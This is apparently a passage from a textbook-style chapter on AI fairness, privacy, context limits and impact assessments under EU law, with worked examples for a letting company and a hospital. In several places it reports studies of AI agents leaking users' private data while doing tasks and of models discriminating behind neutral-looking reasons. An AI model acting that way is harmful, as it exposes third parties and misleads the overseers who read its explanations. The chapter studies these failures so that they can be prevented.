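Newer studies find that fairness instructions sometimes help, but how much is hard to predict. Rotar, Rampisela and Maistro (2026), in *Can Fairness Be Prompted?*, told three language models to be fair when making recommendations. Fairness improved by up to 74%, but in some cases the models began to over-promote particular groups. In *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), two models penalised informal language or non-standard English when grading student work, even though the prompt told them not to. Asking models for reasons slightly increased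 the disparities between groups on average in *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), which tested anonymised résumés in Singapore. Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, had found that asking for reasons also made older models up to 40% less likely to hire anyone.

An engineer might ask a model to act as a fair-minded expert instead of giving it a direct order. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, had five models estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés, each in male and female versions with the same work history. The models played either an ordinary recruiter or a senior expert with fairness training and a standard method. Estimates for the male versions were higher for every model in both roles, by 0.98% to 2.82%, or about $780 to $2,260 a year on an $80,000 salary. The expert role widened the gap in some models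 and narrowed it in others.

Part of that gap came from wording, because the male versions used adjectives such as "decisive" and the female versions used adjectives such as "empathetic". When the researchers kept the adjectives the same in a sample of 300 résumés, a male name, title and pronouns raised the estimate in three of four models playing the recruiter but in only one of four playing the expert. The expert role may therefore have weakened the response to gender itself, but it combined fairness training with long experience and a standard method, so it is unclear which of these mattered. The five models included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, which are now old.

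The bias that instructions are meant to correct has also changed. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave each of 14 models 24,024 pairs of applications, with no anti-bias instruction. The one model from 2023 invited candidates with white-sounding names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with Black-sounding names. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black-sounding names by between 0.4 and 3 points, and four showed no clear gap. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no clear gap on race or gender. An instruction written to counter the 2023 bias might make a newer model less fair, so the engineer should measure a model's bias before trying to correct it.

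Some of this change seems to come from the stage of training in which developers teach models norms. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) compared ten models before and after that stage. The training increased the advantage of female and Black candidates about fivefold and more than doubled the penalty for disabled candidates. Across all the models that had been through it, women were selected 13% more often than otherwise identical men, Black candidates 8% more often than white ones, and disabled candidates 6% less often than others. Before that stage, the models hardly responded to qualifications either, so the small effects found then offer limited reassurance.

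Wang and colleagues suggest that disabled people fared worst because the training data covered them too little. In the safety data for Olmo 3, the one model family whose data they could inspect, texts advocating equality for disabled people were 34% less common than texts advocating gender equality and 40% less common than texts advocating racial equality. Data from one model family cannot establish the cause, but it does suggest that a general principle of equal treatment may protect mainly the groups that the training examples mention.

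All these results depend on how the researchers phrased their tests. Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026), in *Position*, gave a single model four kinds of writing task and counted stereotyped words about four groups. With a 5% limit, the model failed for every group when it continued a story and passed for every group when it wrote a personnel memo. Results also vary by chance. In *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026), the model DeepSeek-R1 had an unfairness rate of 10.88%, but its answers varied 9% of the time even when the identity stayed the same. The letting company should therefore test the exact prompt it will use on the kind of applications it receives, submit some applications twice to see how much the answers vary by chance, and repeat the tests whenever someone edits the prompt.

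### Knowing a privacy norm and following it

In many privacy tests, a model judges whether a described flow of information is appropriate, often by the five parameters of contextual integrity. *AgentCIScope* (2026) distinguishes this from testing whether an agent, a model that acts through email and other software, produces appropriate flows itself. In 2024 Yijia Shao and colleagues found that models that answered questions about privacy well still leaked the same information when they carried out a task. GPT-4 did so in about 26% of cases, even when instructed to protect privacy.

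Newer agents still have this problem. In *Capable but Careless*, Goel and Gurevych (2026) placed 15 agents in a simulated workspace with a calendar, messages, a shopping list and other personal data. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to send a colleague the list of office supplies. The shopping list also contains personal items, and the agent sends those too. Each of the 117 scenarios specified what the message had to include and leave out.

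| Agent | Included everything required | Leaked something |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81.2% | 13.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.1% | 46.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 52.1% | 60.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.6% | 98.3% |

The average leak rate was 67.9%, but the researchers searched for scenarios that had made other models leak, so this figure doesn't estimate how often agents leak in ordinary use. The comparison between agents is more informative. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best at the tasks and leaked the most, so a company that chose an agent for its task performance could pick one of the worst for privacy. Claude Opus 4.7 shows that an agent can be useful and still withhold the information it should.

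Small failure rates add up over a series of tasks. *PrivacyFlow* (Staab, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 986 sequences of about six tasks each. New emails and appointments arrived between tasks, and a hidden list recorded who was allowed to know each sensitive fact. The models handled 68.1% to 89.5% of single tasks without a leak, but only 13.0% to 52.9% of whole sequences. This is roughly what we would expect if leaks were independent, since a model that avoids a leak 89.5% of the time would get through six tasks without one about 51% of the time.

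Adding a privacy instruction to the prompt changed the rate for single tasks by at most 3.2 percentage points, and sometimes for the worse. A compulsory planning stage helped far more, raising the share of sequences without a leak by 22 to 55 points. Before acting, the agent had to trace where each piece of information came from and why it was there, consider what the recipient already knew, and work out what the recipient could infer. It then shared the minimum, refused, or asked the user. Since the same models did much better once they had to plan, they had evidently learned some of the norms but weren't applying them. However, an agent that asks the user whenever it is unsure hands part of the work back to them.

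Training can also narrow the gap. In 2025 Guangchen Lan and colleagues used reinforcement learning on about 700 synthetic examples, rewarding a model for including what a task needed and omitting what it did not. The model leaked less afterwards, including on Shao's test, which it had not trained on. Other researchers train a second model to advise the agent while it works. The results in *Privacy Collapse* suggest that later fine-tuning may undo these gains. Seeing other agents disclose sensitive details may also make an agent more likely to do so, as happened in *Got a Secret?* (2026).

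Some designers therefore move the decision out of the model. *Privacy Conductor* (2026) proposes enforcing contextual integrity in the architecture of a system that searches documents. An agent in such a system decides what to look up as it works, so nobody can vet the documents in advance. Another design, AirGapAgent, gives the agent only the data its task requires before the agent talks to outsiders. If the letting company's assistant never receives the tenant's medical letter, it can't quote the letter to the plumber, but the design still needs a way to determine which data the task requires.

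### Rules or judgement

The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 states that rules are more predictable than judgement, make violations easier to spot and are harder to talk a model out of. But rules fail in situations that their writers did not foresee, so Anthropic generally prefers to explain its reasons and train the model to use judgement. Anthropic also worries that training on rules can have side effects. For example, a model trained to recommend professional help in every emotional conversation might learn that protecting itself matters more than helping the person.

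The constitution keeps a few absolute prohibitions, such as never helping to build biological weapons, but the model is supposed to weigh privacy and fairness against other considerations. The constitution still says that a business using Claude should not be able to turn the model against its own users through illegal discrimination or unauthorised data collection. At the letting company, this rule covers the clerk, who is the user. The applicant is a third party, so she depends more on the model's general concern for people affected by its work.

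*When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2022) explains why exceptions are hard for both written rules and models that learn from examples. Most of us would let a customer who has dropped his spoon go to the front of the line for another, despite the rule against cutting. A written rule fails when it is too general for an unusual case like this, while a learned model fails when the exception looks unlike anything in its training data.

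Relying on the model's judgement seems reasonable for privacy, where the same fact may be proper to tell a doctor but not an employer. It is harder to defend as the only protection against discrimination. Karvonen and Marks found that models can discriminate while giving reasons that look neutral, so an outsider can't tell good judgement from bad by reading those reasons. The company can leave the wording of letters to the model's judgement and still require it to pass a fixed test, such as making the same recommendation when only the surname is changed.

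### Principles in logic, facts from learning

In *Taking Principles Seriously*, Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021) object to learning ethics from behaviour, because the fact that people act in racist ways doesn't imply that they ought to. They propose a hybrid in which people write the ethical principles in formal logic and machine learning supplies only the facts.

The unit of analysis is an action plan, which states the agent's reasons and the action they are supposed to justify. Someone might plan to steal a watch from a shop because he wants it and can get away with it. The generalisation principle asks whether the plan would still make sense if everyone with the same reasons did the same. In logic, with C for the reasons and A for the action, the plan of agent a passes only if

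◇ₐ P( ∀x (C(x) ⇒ A(x)) ∧ C(a) ∧ A(a) )

Here ◇ₐ means "a can rationally believe that" and P means "it is physically possible that". The arrow means that x takes the reasons to justify the action. The thief's plan fails because if everyone stole under these conditions, the shop would install better security and he could no longer get away with it.

The formula produces what Kim and colleagues call a test proposition, whose truth depends on facts about the world. Suppose an ambulance driver uses the siren on every trip, emergency or not, because it gets her there sooner. Her plan is acceptable only if sirens would still save time if every ambulance driver did the same. A system could learn from data how other motorists would react. Kim and colleagues add two more principles, maximising utility and respecting autonomy. The autonomy principle forbids plans that conflict with another person's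 ethical plans unless that person has given informed consent.

The method can also apply to privacy. Suppose the letting company plans to sell applicants' details to insurers because the details are accurate and insurers will pay. If every landlord did this, applicants would probably start to hide information, and the details would no longer be accurate, so the plan would fail. The prediction about applicants could come from a survey or a model of their behaviour.

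This hybrid has an advantage over a model that learns everything because its principle is written down, so people can dispute it and biased data cannot change it. The model can still get facts wrong if its training data is biased. If it wrongly predicts that tenants from one minority will damage a flat, applying a sound principle about protecting property will produce a discriminatory decision. Kim and colleagues' approach also depends on somebody stating the reasons honestly and at the right level of generality.

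### What counts as health data

The division between principles and facts is hardest to maintain inside the terms of the rule itself. Suppose the company adopts this one:

(health data ∧ recipient is a contractor ∧ no explicit consent) → do not send

A program can look up whether the recipient is a contractor and whether the tenant has consented. To decide whether a message contains health data, it needs a classifier, which is another learned model. "I have diabetes" is easy to classify, but "Please don't come on Tuesday, I'm at the clinic" is harder. A request for a grab rail in the bathroom may reveal a disability to the contractor who has to fit it.

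The GDPR defines health data as personal data related to someone's health that reveal information about their health status, and it gives no list of words that qualify. In 2024 the Court of Justice of the EU held that the details customers enter when they order pharmacy-only medicines online are health data, even if no prescription is needed and the customer may be buying for somebody else. Whether a message contains health data is therefore partly a legal judgement, and the people who label the classifier's training examples make that judgement before the logical rule applies.

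In a hypothetical case, the assistant writes 2,000 messages a month to contractors, and 100 of them contain health data without consent. The classifier recognises 95 of these and wrongly flags 4% of the other 1,900, which is 76. The program follows its rule but still discloses five tenants' health data every month, and staff must read 171 blocked messages. With a more cautious setting, the classifier might miss only one message but wrongly flag 15% of the harmless ones, leaving staff with 384 messages to read. Choosing between these settings requires deciding how many disclosures are tolerable, which no formula in the rule specifies.

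Microsoft's checker at Bing depended on its labels in the same way, and agents make the problem worse because they write new text. Staab and colleagues describe leaks in which the agent leaves out the sensitive fact but includes enough context for the recipient to work it out, so a filter that looks for the fact will miss the leak.

The company can rely less on the classifier by labelling information where it enters. It can treat everything a tenant types into the medical adaptations form as health data, and use ordinary code to withhold that form from the assistant when the assistant writes to the plumber. This will sometimes block a harmless remark, and it won't protect a tenant who mentions her dialysis in an email about a broken boiler.

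## Limiting where and for what a system may be used

A system can follow its rules and pass every test, yet cause harm when someone uses it on different people or for a different purpose. Better rules or training data would not prevent this, because requirements and their tests are valid only for the population and purpose they were made for. Designers therefore also need context limits, which restrict what a system may be used for, on whom, by whom or where.

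Suppose the letting company builds a model to predict which tenants will miss a rent payment in the next three months. It is meant for tenants who have already missed one payment, and staff offer a payment plan to everyone it flags. The engineer tests it on the records of 100 such tenants, half of whom missed another payment, and finds a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 20%. A manager likes the results and runs the model on all 600 households, of which only one in twenty will miss a payment.

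| | Tenants who have missed a payment | All tenants |
|---|---|---|
| Will miss a payment | 50 | 30 |
| Of these, flagged | 40 | 24 |
| Will pay on time | 50 | 570 |
| Of these, flagged | 10 | 114 |
| Flags that are right | 40 of 50 (80%) | 24 of 138 (17%) |

With p as the share of true cases, the share of flags that are right is

p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR)

The model and its error rates are the same in both columns, and only p differs. For 80% of its flags to be correct again while it still finds 24 true cases, the model could wrongly flag only six of the 570 reliable households, a false positive rate of about 1%. Its real error rates would probably get worse, because it was trained partly on details of the first missed payment, and most tenants have never missed one.

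The manager then starts using the flags to decide whose lease to renew. A wrong flag used to result in an unnecessary letter, but now a reliable household could lose its home because of one. The engineer's test report is still correct about the 100 tenants she tested, but the manager can learn almost nothing from it about this use.

### The portability trap

Selbst and colleagues call this kind of mistake the portability trap. They trace it partly to the habits of computer scientists, who value code they can reuse anywhere. Machine learning practitioners also sort problems by type of task, so the same classification method can seem suited to predicting reoffending, loan defaults and bad employees. Some researchers have even designed a "fair wrapper" to put around any classifier.

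Such methods depend on assumptions about the world. One is that the data are close enough to the facts that matter. Another, which reweighing relies on, is that groups are alike in whatever matters for the task, so any difference between them in the data must be an error. In the earlier example, one employer was prejudiced and the other had hired every qualified applicant. An engineer who applied the first employer's correction to the second would be relying on an assumption that is false there.

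The trap also exists within a single field, since two courts may have different concerns about fairness. Engineers have techniques for adapting a model to new data, but Selbst and colleagues object that these treat a new context only as a change in statistics. They compare the problem to a case studied by the anthropologist Madeleine Akrich, in which French engineers developed light bulbs and generators that failed in West Africa. The engineers had not considered how villages might share a generator or how people there paid for electricity.

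Selbst and colleagues say that designing for portability will almost always undo fairness. That seems too strong, because a program that compares selection rates between groups works as well in one town as in another, though the conclusion that a particular system is fair is much harder to transfer.

#### COMPAS at sentencing

COMPAS, a program that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending, spread beyond its original purpose. It was developed to help corrections departments make decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, but in Wisconsin its scores also began to appear in the reports that judges read before sentencing. Eric Loomis appealed after a judge who had seen such a report sentenced him to six years in prison.

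In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin upheld the sentence. It let judges continue to see COMPAS scores but barred them from using the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. It also required the reports to carry written warnings, including that COMPAS was developed for decisions after sentencing and that nobody had yet completed a study validating it on Wisconsin's population.

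Selbst and colleagues explain why a change of purpose matters even if the predictions remain accurate. When courts extend risk scores from bail decisions to sentencing, they use them to identify people too dangerous to release. But keeping dangerous people locked up is only one of at least seven reasons for punishment, which also include rehabilitation and deterrence. Judges may give this reason more weight than the others simply because it has a score attached.

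The court's warnings were a weak context limit, because a judge who has read a score can't easily ignore it. Leaving the scores out of the reports would have been easier to enforce.

### Envelopment

In robotics, a robot's envelope is the space it can reach. The philosopher Luciano Floridi shows why envelopes matter with the example of a dishwasher, which works well because it operates inside a closed box built for the task. A humanoid robot at a sink would face far more situations and might mistake a tablet computer for a plate. Floridi uses this idea, called envelopment, to explain when machines succeed, and Robbins (2019) applies it in *AI and the path to envelopment* to decide when they are acceptable.

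Robbins argues that we can accept a model whose reasoning nobody understands if we know its training data, inputs, function, possible outputs and boundaries (the situations it will encounter). For example, if a model for classifying moles was trained mostly on fair-skinned patients, a clinic that knows this can test it on darker skin before using it, or restrict it to the patients it suits.

These limits can compensate for one another. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, could safely receive any input because its only output is a legal move. A driverless car meets endless new situations, and its outputs can kill people. Robbins concluded that such cars would be unethical without an envelope, which he thought would require closing roads to pedestrians, cyclists and human drivers. Robotaxi companies have since used a looser envelope, restricting their cars to mapped areas of certain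 cities, so envelopment seems to be a matter of degree.

Robbins also gives the example of software that listens to emergency calls and alerts the operator to signs of cardiac arrest. He argues that if it misses a case, the caller is no worse off than without it. This is true only if operators ignore the absence of an alert. An operator who relies on the software might take the absence of an alert as reassurance, so the limits also have to cover how people use the output.

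Robbins accepts that an envelope can't repair every fault. If a policing model has learned from data biased against African Americans, somebody has to fix the data or stop using the model. An envelope can also be unjust in itself, for instance if cities rebuild their roads for driverless cars and neglect people who can't afford one.

### Writing a context limit

"Use this model responsibly" is too vague to test. A context limit for the letting company's model could cover seven points.

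| | Limit |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Deciding whom to offer a payment plan, and never renewals, evictions or references |
| Affected population | Current tenants who have missed one payment in the past year |
| Permitted inputs | Payment dates and amounts, but no names, letters or medical forms |
| Users | The two employees who handle late rent |
| Place | The company's 600 flats in this town |
| Period | Twelve months from the last test |
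| Events that suspend use | The model flags fewer than 35 or more than 65 of the last 100 tenants; someone uses a flag for another purpose; the company changes the model or its rent rules |

The number of flags is a useful warning sign because the company can count them immediately, but has to wait months to see who misses a payment. With this model's error rates, the share of tenants it flags is 0.2 + 0.6p, which is 50% for the tenants it was made for and 23% for all tenants. Chance would typically move the count by about five in a group of 100, so the limits of 35 and 65 should cause few false alarms. If the manager ran the model on everyone, it would flag about 23 of the first 100 households, and the company would have to suspend it.

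This check would not detect a change of purpose, because using the flags for lease renewals does not change how many flags there are. To detect such a change, someone has to compare the flags with the leases the company declined to renew.

### Enforcing a context limit

Access controls can enforce several of these limits. The program can accept only the two employees' accounts, reject any tenant without a missed payment, and stop working after twelve months unless the engineer records a new test. It can also log who ran the model and on whom. *Regulating AI by Design* recommends combining such restrictions with staff training, but warns that state actors and outside attackers can tamper with access controls. At a letting company, the more likely problem is that an authorised employee emails the manager a spreadsheet of the flagged names. No control on the model can stop the manager from using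 that spreadsheet, so the company also needs an office rule and someone to check renewals.

If the company supplies the model to another landlord, it needs a contract or licence that repeats the limits, forbids resale and lets the company inspect the logs. A breach would give the company a legal claim, but it would have to discover the breach and be willing to sue a customer. The tenants, who are the ones harmed, usually have no rights under the contract.

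Enforcement also depends on who runs the model. If the company keeps the model on its own servers, it can check each request and cut off a landlord who breaks the terms. A landlord who has downloaded the parameters can run the model on anyone, so developers who publish their models rely almost entirely on the licence.

### Limits in EU law

Under the purpose limitation principle in Article 5 of the GDPR, an organisation must collect personal data for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes, and must not process the data further in a way incompatible with those purposes. If neither consent nor a specific law covers a new purpose, the organisation has to judge whether it is compatible by considering the link between the old and new purposes, the context in which it collected the data, how sensitive the data are, the possible consequences for people, and any safeguards.

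The letting company holds rent records to manage tenancies. Offering help to a tenant who is falling behind is close to that purpose. Using a prediction to end someone's tenancy is harder to defend, because the consequences are much worse, and selling the records to an insurer would be harder still. The principle resembles contextual integrity, but it starts from the organisation's stated purpose, whereas Nissenbaum starts from the norms of the setting. The stated purpose must therefore be specific, because one such as "improving our services" would permit almost anything.

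Purpose limitation does not restrict a truly anonymous model, so the letting company could pass one to an insurer for an unrelated use. Once the insurer entered a real person's details, the principle would apply again, but the insurer would decide the purpose.

#### Intended purpose

The AI Act regulates the system itself. *Article 3* defines a system's intended purpose as the use the provider specifies in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation, including the specific context and conditions. It defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use outside that purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour. The manager who ran the model on all 600 households is an example of such misuse.

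The intended purpose helps determine whether a system counts as high-risk, so a provider might describe it narrowly and ignore how customers actually use the system. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) try to prevent this by requiring any limit on use to be clear and consistent across all the provider's materials. Excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or marketing promote them. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can settle what the AI Act means.

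An organisation that uses a system may also take on the provider's obligations if it changes the system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. For example, if the letting company used its applicant-ranking program to choose which caretakers to hire, it could become responsible for the program as if it had developed it for that purpose, because recruitment is on the Act's high-risk list. These obligations apply from December 2027.

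#### Prohibited practices

Article 5 of the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) bans some uses of AI, including certain kinds of social scoring and inferring a person's race or religion from biometric data. Several of the bans depend on the setting. An employer or school may not use AI to infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons, but the ban does not cover a shop that uses the same software on its customers.

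The list can also grow. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), a June press release, members voted 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, to give final approval to amendments that ban "nudifying" tools and the use of AI to create child sexual abuse material.

### Deciding not to build

Sometimes limiting a system's use is not enough. *Regulating AI by Design* gives the example of a system that allocates scholarships according to academic performance. If nobody can design it to avoid unlawful discrimination, the necessary design measure is not to build it.

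Selbst and colleagues warn that designers who start from a technology and gradually add more of its context never ask whether they should build it at all, a failure they call the solutionism trap. They say a model may be the wrong approach when people still disagree politically about what is fair, or when the setting is too complex to model with the information available. In the second case, an approximation is as likely to make things worse as better.

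The letting company may not need its late-rent model either. Of the 100 tenants who had missed a payment, 50 would miss another, and the model found 40 of them. If staff offered a payment plan to all 100, they would reach all 50 but send 50 more letters than if they used the model. An engineer who only compared models would overlook this option.

Designers can also automate only part of a task. Aizenberg and van den Hoven discuss a university that wants software to advise students on which courses to take. Software could recommend courses that fit a student's grades and specialisation, but a human adviser also builds trust, encourages unfamiliar interests and offers support when the student is anxious. The university could leave that part of the work to people.

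But deciding not to build a system leaves the existing practice in place, which may also be biased, as it was in Amsterdam. A fair comparison has to include the current process and simple improvements to it.

### General-purpose models

Limiting a system to certain contexts requires somebody to say what it is for, which is difficult with a language model that can draft letters, assess applicants and answer medical questions. Robbins acknowledged that his approach would exclude general AI, but in 2019 he thought such AI was still far off. Many offices now use models that accept almost any text and attempt almost any written task.

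Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* that a large language model cannot be made fair in general by strict measures such as demographic parity. One reason is that these measures require a definite population. A court's risk score can be tested on defendants in one district, but a language model's training text does not describe any identifiable population, and the model's users could be anywhere. They also cite a 2021 result by Lechner and colleagues that no nontrivial model can be fair across all the populations to which someone might apply it.

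Different tasks also require different treatment of the same information. A lender should ignore an applicant's gender, but a doctor may need to know whether a patient is pregnant, and someone editing an email about a workplace dispute may need the model to take the dispute's gender dynamics into account. Removing all information about sensitive traits would leave the model with too little information to be useful.

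A third difficulty is that two fair models can form an unfair system. Suppose one model checks applicants' incomes and another checks their references. Each passes 50 of the 100 applicants in group A and 50 of the 100 in group B, so each satisfies demographic parity. But 40 people in group A pass both checks and only 20 in group B do, because the people in group B with good incomes are often not those with good references. If the company shortlists those who pass both, it shortlists 40% of group A and 20% of group B.

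#### How strong the argument is

Anthis and colleagues concede that they did not develop their argument mathematically and that new definitions of fairness might avoid the problems. They also did not measure how closely a model could approach fairness in practice. They still want developers to test models in specific contexts and to share information about real-world use.

Karvonen and Marks greatly reduced racial and gender gaps in a model's hiring decisions by editing its activations. The edit changes the model only while it runs, so an engineer could apply it to hiring and leave it off for medical questions. This seems to weaken one part of the argument, the claim by Anthis and colleagues that existing methods could not remove a sensitive trait for one task without damaging others. Nobody has shown that such edits work for every trait and task, but the obstacle does not seem fundamental.

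Vladimirova and colleagues identify evaluation as the main problem. Researchers use different prompts, settings and measures, so they can't tell whether a correction has made a model fairer. They propose a Fairness Card, a short report that lists the prompts and groups tested and explains how researchers scored answers and counted refusals. Refusals matter because a safety filter may block one group's requests more often than another's, even if the underlying model has not changed. A card would make results comparable, but each result would still apply only to the conditions listed on the card, which fits Anthis and colleagues' point about context.

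The argument is therefore a reason not to declare a general-purpose model fair for every use, but the engineer can still test it for one particular use. If the letting company gives its assistant a fixed prompt and a standard application form, and asks only for a shortlist, she can test it much as she would test the ranking program. Because fair components can combine into an unfair system, she should test the assistant together with the filters around it and the staff who act on its output.

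The Commission's draft guidelines also put pressure on providers to set limits. If a provider presents a system as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the guidelines treat those uses as part of its intended purpose, particularly when they are feasible and foreseeable. A provider that advertises a system for every office task should expect a customer to use it to screen job applicants, even if the provider would say it only allowed that use and did not intend it. If Anthis and colleagues are right, the provider also cannot show that the system is fair for all those uses at once, so it has good reason to restrict some of them.

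The engineer can limit the outputs of the letting company's assistant more easily than its inputs, since applicants can write anything in their letters. The engineer can let the assistant propose a shortlist and save draft replies, but give it no way to send those replies, change a rent or open existing tenants' files.

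## Assessing impact before and after release

In an impact assessment, an organisation examines in writing how a system may affect people's rights, including people the designers never thought about. It writes the assessment before using the system and revises it afterwards. DUO used its risk score for eleven years without ever evaluating it, and even a basic assessment would have made someone ask which students the score selected.

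### Assessing a patient call list

A hypothetical hospital discharges 500 patients a week, and its nurses have time to phone 100 of them a few days later to ask about pain, medicines and warning signs. The hospital wants to buy a machine-learning model that ranks patients by risk, so that the nurses can call the top 100.

The assessment starts with a description of the system and its setting. This has to cover what the staff do with the output as well as the model itself. The hospital could write:

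The model estimates each patient's chance of an emergency readmission within 30 days from age, diagnosis, medicines and past admissions. Two nurses phone the 100 patients with the highest estimates, and nobody phones the other 400.

A supplier's brochure would probably leave out the last sentence, although most of the possible harm lies there. Next, the team lists the people the system could affect, including those who will never know it exists:

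> Patients below the cut-off, especially those who live alone, have no phone or need an interpreter. Relatives who care for them. The nurses.

The team then rates each possible harm by severity and likelihood. Severity depends on how serious the harm is, how many people it could reach and whether anyone can undo it. The team should base likelihood on evidence where possible. The hospital therefore runs the model on ten weeks of old records and checks which patients later needed emergency treatment at any hospital in the region.

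| | No interpreter needed | Interpreter needed |
|---|---|---|
| Patients discharged | 4,500 | 500 |
| Later needed emergency treatment | 450 | 50 |
| Of these, in the top 100 for their week | 284 (63%) | 16 (32%) |

The model misses two thirds of the patients in the smaller group who needed help. The supplier trained it on readmissions to this hospital, but many of these patients had gone to another one nearer home, so the training data counted them as well. The hospital enters two harms:

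A patient who needs an interpreter could rank too low, and nobody might notice that she is getting worse. This risk is rated 4 of 4 for severity and 3 of 4 for likelihood. A nurse could also leave a voicemail that reveals a diagnosis to someone else in the household, a risk rated 2 of 4 for both.

The hospital should act on every harm with a severity of 4, however unlikely it is. The common shortcut of multiplying severity by likelihood gives a rare death (4 × 1) the same score as a constant nuisance (1 × 4).

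The team consults the people affected before it chooses any measures, while their answers can still change something:

> Eleven former patients and three interpreters took part. Several patients never answer calls from hidden numbers. Two asked why the hospital does not phone everyone.

At ten minutes each, 400 more calls would take about 67 hours a week, or nearly two extra full-time nurses. The hospital may decide that it can't afford them, but a team that examined only the model would not have considered the option. Each measure it does choose should address a listed harm and have somebody responsible for it:

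> The supplier should retrain the model on emergency treatment at any hospital in the region. The head of nursing should make sure that the hospital's number shows on every call, that voicemails contain no medical details, and that the other 400 patients are texted a number to ring. Nurses should make 20 extra calls a week to randomly chosen patients below the cut-off, including ten who need an interpreter.

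Suppose the retrained model puts 275 of the 450 patients (61%) and 28 of the 50 (56%) in the top 100. It finds nine fewer people in the larger group than before and twelve more in the smaller one. The hospital makes the random calls because it would otherwise learn little about the people it doesn't phone. Emergency records also become a misleading check once the calls begin, since a patient whose emergency a nurse prevented will look like a false alarm.

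Someone outside the project then decides whether to proceed, using a standard that she set before she saw the results:

> The limit was a gap of ten percentage points between the groups. The first model had a gap of 31 points, and the retrained model has a gap of five. The medical director approves a six-month trial.

She approves only a trial because the test included just 50 patients who needed both an interpreter and emergency treatment. With so few patients, the true gap could plausibly be as large as 20 points.

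The hospital then publishes the assessment, including the test that the first model failed:

> The website has the full assessment and both test results, except for two pages on network security. It also lists a phone number for complaints.

The last step is to fix the events that will reopen the assessment:

> A reassessment is due after six months, or at once if the supplier changes the model, anyone uses the ranking for another purpose, or the random calls to either group reveal more than 25 urgent problems. The head of nursing may suspend the model in the meantime and let the nurses choose whom to call.

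Over six months, the nurses would make 260 random calls to each group. In the second test, about 5% of patients below the cut-off needed emergency treatment, so around 13 urgent problems per group would be normal.

### Four official instruments

Several official instruments require or recommend parts of this procedure. They differ most in what happens after a bad result.

| | Who must act | When | What follows from a bad result |
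|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection impact assessment (GDPR, Article 35) | Any controller whose use of personal data is likely to create a high risk | Before the processing, with a review when the risk changes | If a high risk remains, the controller must consult the regulator, which can forbid the processing |
| Fundamental rights impact assessment (AI Act, Article 27) | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and users of AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance pricing, if the system is on the list of high-risk uses | Before first use, with updates when something changes | The deployer reports the results to the market surveillance authority, but needs no approval |
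| HUDERIA (Council of Europe) | Nobody, since the method is not binding | From planning until the system goes out of use | The team draws up a plan to reduce the harm |
| Algorithmic Impact Assessment (Canada) | Federal departments that automate administrative decisions | Before the system goes live, with updates when its function or scope changes | A higher score brings stricter safeguards, and the highest level requires approval from the Treasury Board |

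The hospital has to carry out the data protection assessment now, because it would process health data on a large scale. It must describe the processing, explain why it is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks and list its measures. The EDPB adopted a standard template only in April 2026, as it announced in *Enhancing compliance and consistency* (2026). That was almost eight years after the GDPR began to apply, a delay that some privacy professionals called "mind boggling", according to PPC Land's *EDPB's first ever DPIA template finally lands but experts want more* (2026). A regulator can stop the processing, but it learns of a case through the assessment only if the controller concludes that a high risk remains despite its measures. An organisation that overrates its measures therefore does not have to consult the regulator.

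Article 27 of the AI Act requires an assessment that covers six things: how and for what purpose the deployer will use the system, for how long and how often, whom it may affect, the specific risks to them, the human oversight, and what the deployer will do if the risks materialise, including how people can complain. Unlike the hospital's procedure, it does not require the deployer to consult anyone or decide whether to proceed. Recital 96, which explains the article, mentions involving affected groups only as an option. Public authorities must put a summary of the assessment in an EU database but need not publish the whole document.

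The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, commissioned the Alan Turing Institute to do early work on the Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law Impact Assessment (HUDERIA). *Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law Assurance Framework* (Leslie, Burr and colleagues, 2021) proposes starting with a questionnaire that estimates a project's risks to determine how much further work it needs. Affected people then help judge how severe each harm would be and design measures against it. Finally, the team builds an "assurance case", a structured argument that ties each claim about the system to evidence. The hospital's team, for example, would have to cite the second test to support the claim that the model serves both language groups. A Council of Europe committee adopted a HUDERIA methodology in November 2024. Of the four instruments, HUDERIA gives affected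 people the largest role and has the least legal force.

Canada's version, introduced in 2019, converts the answers to a long questionnaire into a percentage and sorts systems into four levels. A department that earns at least 80% of the available points for its safeguards gets a 15% deduction from its risk score. A system that scored 52%, just inside the third level, would drop to the second and face fewer requirements. The deduction rewards safeguards but also gives departments a reason to describe them favourably. Departments have to publish the results, so outsiders can at least check the answers.

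### The AI Act timetable in December 2026

Article 27 does not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI postponed it, along with the other duties for high-risk systems, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), the Omnibus made the first formal amendments to the Act.

| Date | What applies |
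|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original list of prohibited practices |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules outside the high-risk chapter, such as telling people that they are dealing with a chatbot |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on "nudifying" tools and on AI that creates child sexual abuse material |
| 2 September 2027 | Deadline for the Commission's guidance on how providers should monitor systems after release |
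| 2 December 2027 | Duties for systems that are high-risk because of their use, including Article 27 |
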